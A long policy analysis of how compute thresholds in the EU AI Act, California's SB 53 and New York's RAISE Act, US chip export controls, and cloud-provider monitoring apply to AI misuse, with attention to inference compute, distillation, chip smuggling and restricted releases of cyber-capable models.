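Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold matters especially for open-weight models, because providers of open-source models below it don't have to supply most of the technical documentation. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

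The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed many rules for high-risk uses of AI. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, according to the National Law Review. The threshold is still 10²⁵ in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish information about catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. On 27 March 2026, New York's governor signed amendments that brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027.

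Both states set a high bar for a catastrophe, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The risks covered include expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon and cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention. Most known misuse falls well short of these criteria. In the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, people chose the targets and approved the most important steps, and nobody has reported damage close to $1 billion.

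Whether a law sets its threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations may determine whether it covers the best open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights for each token. By the usual formula, its pre-training would cross the EU threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, but the American thresholds only after 160 trillion. The Commission lists a much smaller model that was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro could therefore easily be above the EU threshold and below the American ones, unless Moonshot used a great deal of compute on reinforcement learning.

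### What developers have to count

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Later training usually took about 1% as much, and the highest figure they knew of for a language model was 14%. Developers also repeat later training so often that measuring it each time would be impractical.

The share of training compute used for reinforcement learning has grown since then. Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning on its Grok 4 model as for pre-training. If a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for each, the total is 1.4 × 10²⁶, which is above the American thresholds, while pre-training alone is below them.

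All three laws count later training toward their thresholds. California's threshold covers the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses almost the same wording. Neither text mentions synthetic data. Compute that a model uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning presumably counts, but it is less clear whether a developer has to count compute used to write a data set for training a different model.

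Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. This includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

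The guidelines also list exceptions. Developers don't have to count:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- safety tests and other evaluations
- failed experiments that only taught the researchers something
- the training of a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning
- the training of a parent model whose outputs the new model learns from

The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They accept estimates within 30% of the reported figure. A model reported at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, slightly more than the threshold.

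The exception for parent models could let a highly capable model stay below the threshold. For example, a developer might train a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, which would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a GPT-4-level model with a trillion weights generated one trillion of those tokens, that would take another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the EU threshold because it excludes the 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the parent model.

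The New York legislature's first version of the RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Willkie (2025). The final version leaves them out, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains.

Under the EU rules, a person or company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less. The rule spares thousands of harmless businesses paperwork, but it also means that the threshold rarely applies to the person who makes an open-weight model easier to misuse.

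### Running a model for longer doesn't change its status

Running a model for longer does not move it over any of these thresholds. The EU counts compute used for activities meant to improve a model before deployment, and the two American laws count compute used for training and modifications. The compute used to generate tokens that a customer buys for an attack would count only if the developer later trained the model on those tokens.

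The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. The criteria include test results, how independently the model works, what tools it can use and how many people use it. Officials could therefore consider what a model does with a large token budget. Ord notes that California's law doesn't allow a similar switch to thresholds based on ability.

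However, designation may come too late for an open-weight model, since nobody can recall the weights. The Act also defines the relevant capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level will change over time. Misuse risk depends more on the absolute level, because a model that can break into a hospital's network remains just as dangerous to the hospital after a more capable model is released.

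Most specialised biology models also fall outside the Act, because its systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models. The Commission's examples of models outside that category include models for weather and physical systems. Evo 2, which generates DNA sequences, is probably outside it too, whatever its training compute.

### Twenty-five times the inference

Ruiloba Portilla estimated that replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore need about 25 times (10^1.4) as much inference compute to match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. The published token counts give a factor of 14. Ord's rule, that one order of magnitude of inference replaces 0.7 orders of magnitude of training, gives 27.

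Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP needs 4 million tokens for some task. The table shows what a 10²⁴ FLOP model would need to do the same task, and to match even larger models, at AISI's price of $85 per 100 million tokens. It assumes that the stronger model always needs 4 million tokens and that the exchange rate holds over the whole range.

| Model to match | Times the inference | Tokens | Cost |
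|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 25 | 100 million | $85 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 630 | 2.5 billion | $2,100 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 16,000 | 63 billion | $54,000 |

On these figures, a lone amateur could afford enough compute to cross the EU threshold, and a lone professional could afford enough to cross the American ones. A smaller model would probably also cost less per token.

But the exchange rate comes from one score on one science exam, and the lower rows are much less believable than the first. Gains from more inference compute often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and in AISI's hacking tests newer models solved tasks that older ones couldn't. A tenfold gap in training compute therefore looks fairly easy to close on tasks that the weaker model can sometimes do, but there is no good evidence that anyone can close a thousandfold gap.

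Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* gives DeepSeek-R1 as a real example of a model below the EU's training-compute threshold. DeepSeek trained it with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold, and it matched the results OpenAI had reported for o1. A training-compute threshold can therefore miss a leading model. The example doesn't show that inference made up for less training compute, because OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute and DeepSeek may have used better methods.

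### When a model's inference trains its successor

The distinction between training and inference is least clear when developers use one to improve the other, as in iterated distillation and amplification. A developer gives a model extra inference compute so that it produces better answers than it could give immediately, then trains a new model to give those answers without the extra compute. The developer repeats the process with the new model, which produces still better answers for training the next one.

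AlphaGo Zero, the Go program described earlier, is the clearest success. Its network learned to predict the moves that search chose and to estimate who was winning. DeepMind corrected those estimates using the results of the games.

After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol. Within 72 hours, it was beating that version 100 games to none. The longest run took 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds of 25,000 games each. The figure of 4.9 million games that is sometimes quoted comes from a three-day run.

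Nearly all of the compute in this process was inference. If the search runs the network 1,000 times to choose a move, and training on that move once takes as much compute as three runs, inference makes up 99.7% of the total. A law that counted only the compute used to adjust the weights would miss almost all the compute that made the program strong. The EU's rule would count the inference compute for a general-purpose model, because the games are private synthetic data.

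The same arithmetic gives a less extreme result for a language model. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights generates a trillion tokens of worked solutions, and the developer keeps the best tenth for training. Generating all the solutions takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP and training on the best tenth takes 6 × 10²², so inference accounts for about 77% of the compute in each round. If the developer keeps improving the same model, the EU total grows by 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP a round and would reach 10²⁵ after about 38 rounds even if it started from zero.

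If the developer instead trains a new model from scratch each time, the count restarts because the parent's training is exempt. Each model could stay below the threshold while the series used far more compute.

Nobody outside the companies knows how well this works for language models. In October 2025, Ord wrote that no laboratory had visibly succeeded with it, and that progress might stop after a few rounds or require larger and larger models. Ruiloba Portilla's 2026 analysis found only circumstantial evidence. Developers are making models that are cheap to run, and good reasoning is quickly getting cheaper to produce, so the conditions for the process exist. But developers have many other reasons to want cheap models, such as lower electricity bills.

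Small models may also be limited in what they can learn. Ruiloba Portilla cites research showing that a model below a certain size can't learn rare and complex tasks even from unlimited data, because common tasks take up its capacity. Writing a difficult exploit could be one of those tasks.

If the process works, it should work best where a program can check the answers, so hacking is a better candidate than laboratory biology.

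Ord also worries that companies could improve models for their own use without outsiders knowing. In Ord's reading, the EU's rules require oversight only when a company places a model on the EU market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to rely on that reading, because the Act may also apply to models they never release publicly. New York's law requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Unreleased models still pose a misuse risk, because an employee could abuse one or an outsider could steal it.

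### A lower threshold for models that reason

One remedy Ord discusses is to have two thresholds. Rules would apply to every model pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and also to models pre-trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP if their developers had trained them to use large amounts of inference compute.

This would cover DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, but not gpt-oss-20b. Ord objects that it complicates a simple rule, because officials would have to decide which kinds of later training count. A bigger problem now is that developers train most leading models to reason, so the threshold would in practice be 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $1.4 million of compute. Many start-ups and some universities can afford that, so regulators would lose much of the benefit of dealing with only a few companies.

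### Declared budgets and larger tests

Caparelli Piochi wants to keep the threshold and add rules about inference. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to the model. They would test the model for dangerous abilities at that budget and at smaller ones. For high-risk uses, they would also keep records of the model's reasoning and let auditors see them.

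The tests are the most useful part. When AISI allowed frontier models 20 times as many tokens, its estimate of the length of hacking task they can do rose from about 2 hours to about 14. A developer who tests only with the lower token limit could therefore badly underestimate what a customer can do with the same model. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

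A declared limit per call would do less to stop misuse. Caparelli Piochi points out that an agent may call a model hundreds of times during one task, so an attacker could stay within the limit on each call and still use 100 million tokens. Testers would need to set a budget for the whole task and allow for repeated attempts and for attackers who use more compute than the testers did. Scores in AISI's tests were still rising at 50 million tokens, so even a large test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

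Caparelli Piochi argues that an agent's total inference compute can far exceed the compute used to train its model. This is plausible for all of a popular model's users combined, but a single attack uses far less compute than training. An attack that uses 100 million tokens with a GPT-4-level model takes about 1/300,000 of the training compute, so a regulator looking for unusually large amounts of compute wouldn't notice it.

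None of these measures works well for open-weight models. The developer can recommend a budget in the model's documentation, but anyone with the weights can ignore it and keep no records. Caparelli Piochi accepts this and adds that distilled models would need separate rules requiring developers to disclose where their training data came from.

### Rules for companies

Laws could also apply to companies instead of individual models. Ord mentions such a proposal by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan as a possible answer to the secrecy around internal models. A company that met some criterion, such as very high revenue or spending on AI research, would have duties covering everything it develops, however it divides its compute between training and inference. It couldn't avoid these duties by training a series of smaller models.

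The RAISE Act uses both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Any developer of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP must publish basic information and report serious incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks. A company that has not developed a model above the compute threshold is exempt from these requirements, whatever its revenue.

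Company-based rules would do little about a small developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights. A revenue test could make this worse if it exempted a young company with a very capable model and few paying customers. It also wouldn't cover businesses that only run other people's models, which the New York law also leaves out. Those businesses may be the only ones able to see an attacker using an open-weight model on rented chips.

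### Treaty limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team proposes a much stricter measure, a treaty under which countries would stop work on superintelligence until they knew how to build it safely. According to Ruiloba Portilla, the treaty would have three limits. The last column uses the same chip price as before.

| Training compute | Rule | Rough cost of reaching it |
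|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Developers must declare the run and get approval | $14,000 |
| 10²³ FLOP of post-training | Prohibited above this | $140,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited above this | $1.4 million |

These limits would ban training a new GPT-4-level model, which takes about 60 times the highest amount allowed. They would also tightly restrict the cycle of inference and training. A single round in the earlier example, which generates a trillion tokens, takes 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP and would exceed the post-training limit if the agreement counted the data generation.

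Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference compute weakens training-compute thresholds but does not make them useless. The analysis does not cover making repeated attempts at a task and checking each one, the method that may help hackers most.

A ban on training would affect future abilities more than present misuse, because people could still run the open-weight models they have already downloaded and improve them with better scaffolds. The lowest limit would also be hard to enforce, because many small businesses could afford a $14,000 training run, and that price is not far above a lone professional's budget. Governments would have to monitor an enormous number of ordinary computing customers to find the few breaking the rules.

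### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use training compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination. Tests of what a model can do would then determine which safeguards it needs. They did not claim that training compute measures danger precisely. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* takes the same view, and adds that regulators need a way to update the threshold.

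Treating the threshold as a filter answers much of the criticism, because a filter can miss some models and still be useful if regulators have another way to find the important ones. Ord agrees that the most capable models will probably still be those with a lot of training compute, since they benefit from extra inference too. AISI's results support this, because newer models gained more than older ones from the same increase in tokens. A threshold is therefore reasonably good at identifying the most capable models.

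A fixed training-compute threshold is a poor way to identify when a dangerous ability becomes widely available. That may happen when a company releases a cheaper model, trained with less compute, months after the most advanced models acquired the ability. The cheaper model may cause more harm than the earlier ones because more people can use it, but its training compute could fall below the threshold.

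Regulators could lower the threshold to allow for misusers' extra inference compute. If they expect misusers to use 100 times the usual amount, an exchange rate of 1.4 means dividing the threshold by about 27. The EU's 10²⁵ would become about 4 × 10²³, low enough to include gpt-oss-20b. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise thresholds over time. Models may prove less dangerous than regulators feared, defences may improve, and falling prices will bring more small companies within the rules.

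The California Legislature wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models that come from smaller companies or are "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

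## Chip export controls

Governments can also try to limit AI by restricting the chips needed for training and inference. Since 2022, the United States has required licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. How much this hinders misuse depends on how many chips an attack requires and on whether the rules are based on the features that make a chip good at running a model.

### Calculation for training, memory for inference

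In training, a chip processes many tokens at once, so training speed depends mainly on how many calculations the chip can do per second. Thousands of chips also have to keep exchanging their changes to the weights, which requires very fast links between them.

To produce one token of text, a chip has to read every weight the model uses from memory, but it does only about two calculations with each. A chip that serves one user therefore spends most of its time waiting for data, so its speed depends on memory bandwidth (the amount of data it can read per second). It also needs enough memory to hold the weights and the text so far.

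US rules have mainly restricted chips according to how much calculation they can do. The measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. In October 2023, the government restricted most data-centre chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then designed the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368. The table gives Nvidia's published specifications.

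| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s |
| H200 | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s |

If a model's weights take up 70 GB and the chip reads all of them for each token, the H20 could generate at most 57 tokens a second for a single user and the H100 at most 48, although the H100 calculates almost seven times as fast.

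The H20 loses this advantage when many people use it at once, because a chip can read the weights once and generate the next token for all of them. With 8-bit numbers, the H20 reaches its calculating limit at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 at about 295. Calculating speed also limits how fast a chip can process input text. The H20 therefore suits someone running a few copies of a model better than a company with millions of customers.

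In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China as well, but allowed sales again later that year.

### What the United States lets China buy

The rules now take memory bandwidth into account. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, made it easier to sell the H200 and similar chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's main Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, exceed both limits.

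A seller can ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to users in the United States. The Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. President Trump announced in December 2025 that the US government would receive 25% of the proceeds from H200 sales, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

In July, a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which have to stay outside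 the mainland.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then stopped shipping them without explaining why (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 chips.

### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in December, chairman Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up work on their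 models (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts large rentals of computing power. Sellers now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count as one if they are linked to work as a unit. Data centres that already provide this much to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

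Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H200s or 5,070 H20s, but the H20s together have more than five times the memory bandwidth of the H200s. The rule may not count H20s, because Nvidia designed them to fall just below the category the rule covers. Measuring processing performance therefore still leaves a gap for inference.

The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. It abolishes an export category for the weights of closed AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A January 2025 rule had created that category, but the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the January rule.

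Congress has been working on bills that would go further. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, which could reveal a smuggled chip but not what anyone was using it for. The AI Overwatch Act would keep Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire expected Congress to pass the latter two bills by the end of the year.

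### Smuggling and the case of Megaspeed

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled to China (NPR, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*).

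Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting them to China. McGuire writes that Huang gave no clear answer and denied having known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

McGuire's account of Megaspeed, which draws on New York Times reporting, shows how hard it is to enforce rules that depend on who the buyer is. In October 2023, the government tightened its controls to block sales to Chinese companies anywhere in the world. Three weeks later, a new company in Singapore took ownership of Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then got a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing, and used the financing to buy AI chips. Sellers didn't need a licence because Megaspeed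 was, on paper, a Singaporean company.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Nvidia's other customers continued to supply it with chips. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply a Chinese-owned company even outside China. The reminder doesn't help if the seller can't tell, or doesn't ask, who owns the buyer.

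Nobody has published a reliable total for smuggled chips. At $30,000 each, every billion dollars would buy about 33,000.

### How many chips an attack takes

In early 2025, DeepSeek published figures for its online service, which ran on Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 was a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made for China before the 2023 rules restricted the H800 too. On average, a server with eight H800s generated about 14,800 output tokens a second or processed about 73,700 input tokens a second, counting input it had already processed and stored.

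That works out to 1,850 written tokens per second per chip. An attack that used 100 million tokens would take 15 chip-hours if the model wrote all of them, and about three if it only read them. AI agents read far more than they write, so 15 chip-hours is a high estimate for DeepSeek's model.

Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 2.8 times as many weights per token as DeepSeek's model did, which would raise the estimate to about 42 chip-hours. DeepSeek also shared each chip among many customers, whereas someone who rented 16 chips to run Kimi K3.1 Pro privately for a day would use 384 chip-hours, even if the model produced few tokens.

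The table compares attacks with other uses of the same kind of chip. It uses the 15-hour estimate and, for training, the earlier assumption of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The mass service is hypothetical, with 100 million users each using 100,000 tokens a day.

| Use | Chip-hours | Chips needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One attack, 100 million tokens | 15 | 1 |
| State campaign, 10,000 such attacks | 150,000 | 210 |
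| Training a GPT-4-level model | 42 million | 58,000 |
| Mass service for 30 days | 45 million | 63,000 |
| Training run of 10²⁷ FLOP | 690 million | 960,000 |

### Who the controls affect

Export controls barely affect a lone attacker or a criminal group. Such attackers can use a model through an ordinary account or a stolen key, so the provider or the victim supplies the chips. If they rent chips, the November rule doesn't apply to them, because it covers large amounts of computing power for companies based in certain countries. Identity checks by cloud companies matter much more. The older Nvidia chips and Apple desktops that Puri found sufficient for cheap scams have no export restrictions.

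A state could run the 10,000-attack campaign on 210 chips, which fit in 27 servers. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $6.3 million, less than the $10 million that RAND's scale allows for a standard state operation. The state could also rent the chips without reaching the new threshold. A data centre with 760 H200s could run more than 36,000 such attacks in a month, even if H200s were no faster than H800s. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, it could still run about 13,000. The Chinese state-sponsored group in Anthropic's 2025 case needed no chips of its own, because it used Claude on American companies' machines.

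Training a GPT-4-level model on the same 760 chips, however, would take more than six years, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about a century. A developer needs tens of thousands of chips, preferably close together, and that many are much harder to smuggle or rent unnoticed. Controls can therefore slow the training of new models. They can also force a government to choose between using its chips for training and using them to provide AI to millions of people or to large parts of its army.

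Slower training could also affect small attackers, many of whom use Chinese open-weight models. If Moonshot or DeepSeek takes longer to train its next model, attackers have to wait longer to download it. This delay may be the main way export controls reduce everyday misuse, but nobody has measured the effect. Open models' lag behind closed models in hacking ability has shortened since 2025, but it might have shortened more without the controls, or developers may have got around them by renting and smuggling chips.

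### Should inference chips face equally strict rules?

The best reason for stricter rules is that chips suited to inference also help with training. In the earlier example of a model that learns from its own worked solutions, generating the solutions took 77% of the compute. A developer could use H20s for that part and reserve chips that calculate faster for adjusting the weights.

A shortage of inference chips also limits how many copies of a model a state can run at once. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Controls on these chips would therefore restrict a state more as AI comes to rely on inference. But Ord notes that inference can be spread across many sites much more easily than training, so governments would have to watch far more than a few giant data centres.

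Puri also warns that controls tight enough to stop small-scale misuse would hurt chipmakers, strain international relations and hinder research. Such controls would have to cover ordinary computers too. Apple's M2 Ultra chip reads memory at 800 GB/s, enough to generate up to 11 tokens a second with the 70 GB model in the earlier example. James reports that domestic chips have taken over much of the Chinese market, so customers there have an alternative to Nvidia.

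Limiting memory bandwidth as well as calculation makes sense for large shipments and rentals, because a state needs many chips to train models or deploy them widely. The January rule does this for sales, but the November threshold for rentals still counts only calculation. Lowering that threshold far enough to stop a 210-chip campaign would bring many small data centres under the rule, and the state could still divide the work among several of them.

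## Checks by cloud companies and model providers

Someone who rents two servers for a day, or pays for 100 million tokens through an ordinary account, falls far below any limit on chips or training compute. The companies that supply the servers and tokens are better placed to stop an attack, because the work runs on their machines. Model providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI run their own models for customers. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google rent out computing power and also run other developers' models.

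### Identity, content and usage

Banks have to find out who their customers are, and Goemans and colleagues discuss a similar duty for cloud companies. Identity checks could keep out known criminals and give investigators a name after an attack. But critics say these checks conflict with other rules, such as privacy rules.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that identity checks are harder to apply to inference than to training. Training involves a few large customers who book many chips for a long time, while inference arrives as an enormous number of small requests, many of them from software. A cloud company may know which business holds an account without knowing which of that business's users is responsible for a request.

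Cloud companies could also check what customers ask a model to do. If the cloud company runs the model, an automated system could keep and inspect records only when a very precise detector finds signs of a particular misuse, such as work on a pathogen. If the customer rents chips and runs a private copy of a model, the cloud company may not be able to see the text. Checking it might require advances in confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read. Even then, Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

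A less intrusive method is to look for unusual patterns in how much computing a customer uses, without reading any text.

According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and lets approved customers choose to have none of their content retained. The French-speaking hacker's campaign using stolen keys lasted a month, so the earliest records of a similar campaign might already be gone if investigators started only after it ended.

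### Would an attack stand out?

Monitoring usage patterns should work best for misuse that benefits from a lot of inference compute, such as searching code for flaws. But Goemans and colleagues are unsure whether such work uses enough compute to stand out now, or will in the future.

Published usage limits suggest that a single attack wouldn't use enough compute to stand out. According to Ansari, Anthropic's standard limits in May 2026 ranged from 30,000 input tokens a minute in the lowest tier to up to 10 million in the highest. A customer at the top limit could have a model read 100 million tokens in ten minutes, or 14.4 billion in a day. An attack on the scale of AISI's network tests would therefore use less than 1% of one large customer's daily limit. Two rented servers running Kimi K3.1 Pro would also look ordinary, whether the model was writing accounting software or attacking a hospital.

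Even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms, because attackers are rare. Suppose a company has a million customers, 100 of whom are attackers, and its detector flags 90% of attackers and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers, so fewer than 1% of the flagged customers would be attackers.

Goemans and colleagues think the checks look most promising in combination. If the company inspected records only when a second, independent detector with the same accuracy also raised an alarm, it would examine 81 attackers and about 100 innocent customers. That is a manageable number, but the two detectors probably wouldn't be independent. A security company that searches its clients' software for flaws uses a lot of inference and writes about attacks, so it could set off both detectors. Knowing who the customer is helps, because a verified security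 company has a legitimate reason for both activities.

Heavy use has exposed attackers before, including the Chinese state-sponsored group in 2025. But Ansari warns that an alarm based on the amount of compute will become less useful, because better methods keep reducing the compute a given task needs. For example, an alarm set for GPT-6 Astra's usage could miss attacks that need less compute with GPT-6.2 Astra.

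### Twenty ways to govern inference

Ansari's September 2026 paper is a taxonomy of 20 mechanisms for governing AI when people run it. Monitoring mechanisms record details such as how many tokens each request uses and which account sent it. Verification mechanisms provide evidence that those records are true, for example by proving which model produced an answer. Enforcement mechanisms restrict use through filters, access rules, rate limits and the power to cut off a customer.

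Ansari rated how soon each mechanism could be ready:

| Category | Available now | 2 to 3 years | 5 to 10 years | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ratings are based on research papers and on product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. A mechanism counts as available if at least one major provider already sells or uses the basic technology. This standard is low enough that reports on dangerous-capability tests qualify, even though outsiders have to trust the company that wrote them.

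A second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, chosen at random, and agreed with Ansari on five. The second rater rated the other two one step more cautiously. If the second rater was right, 13 mechanisms are available rather than 15. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. Seven ratings are too few for either figure to be reliable.

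Ansari's assessment of whom the mechanisms would stop is more useful for judging misuse. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 as adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources, and three against a highly capable one, such as an intelligence service or a sophisticated criminal network. None is adequate if the company running the model is itself a highly capable adversary, such as a state. These judgements are Ansari's own too, but they match the incidents, in which ordinary account controls slowed attackers but did not reliably keep out skilled ones.

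### Access for defenders first

A provider can limit a new model to people it trusts. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access so they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for a public release.

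In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic also searched open-source software and found flaws, including one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for it that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website. The library's developers have since fixed the flaw.

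The head start helps only if defenders can repair software quickly enough. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, who had fixed 75 (14%). Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. This count is probably too low, because Anthropic may have missed unannounced fixes and many reports were recent. Even so, a few weeks of restricted access would probably leave many known flaws open.

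Google restricted access to its Gemini 4 Carbon model for less than two weeks. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 28 October as Google's strongest, with leading cybersecurity abilities. At first, only selected defenders could use it, and Google planned a wider release after gathering feedback and improving its safeguards (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*).

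Those defenders belonged to the Fairwind Program. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes it as limited access for governments and trusted partners. KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) reports that the programme had more than 650 partners, including hospitals, telecommunications companies and banks. Applicants must pass a background check and may give access only to their own security teams. They must also use a phishing-resistant login method and log how they use the model.

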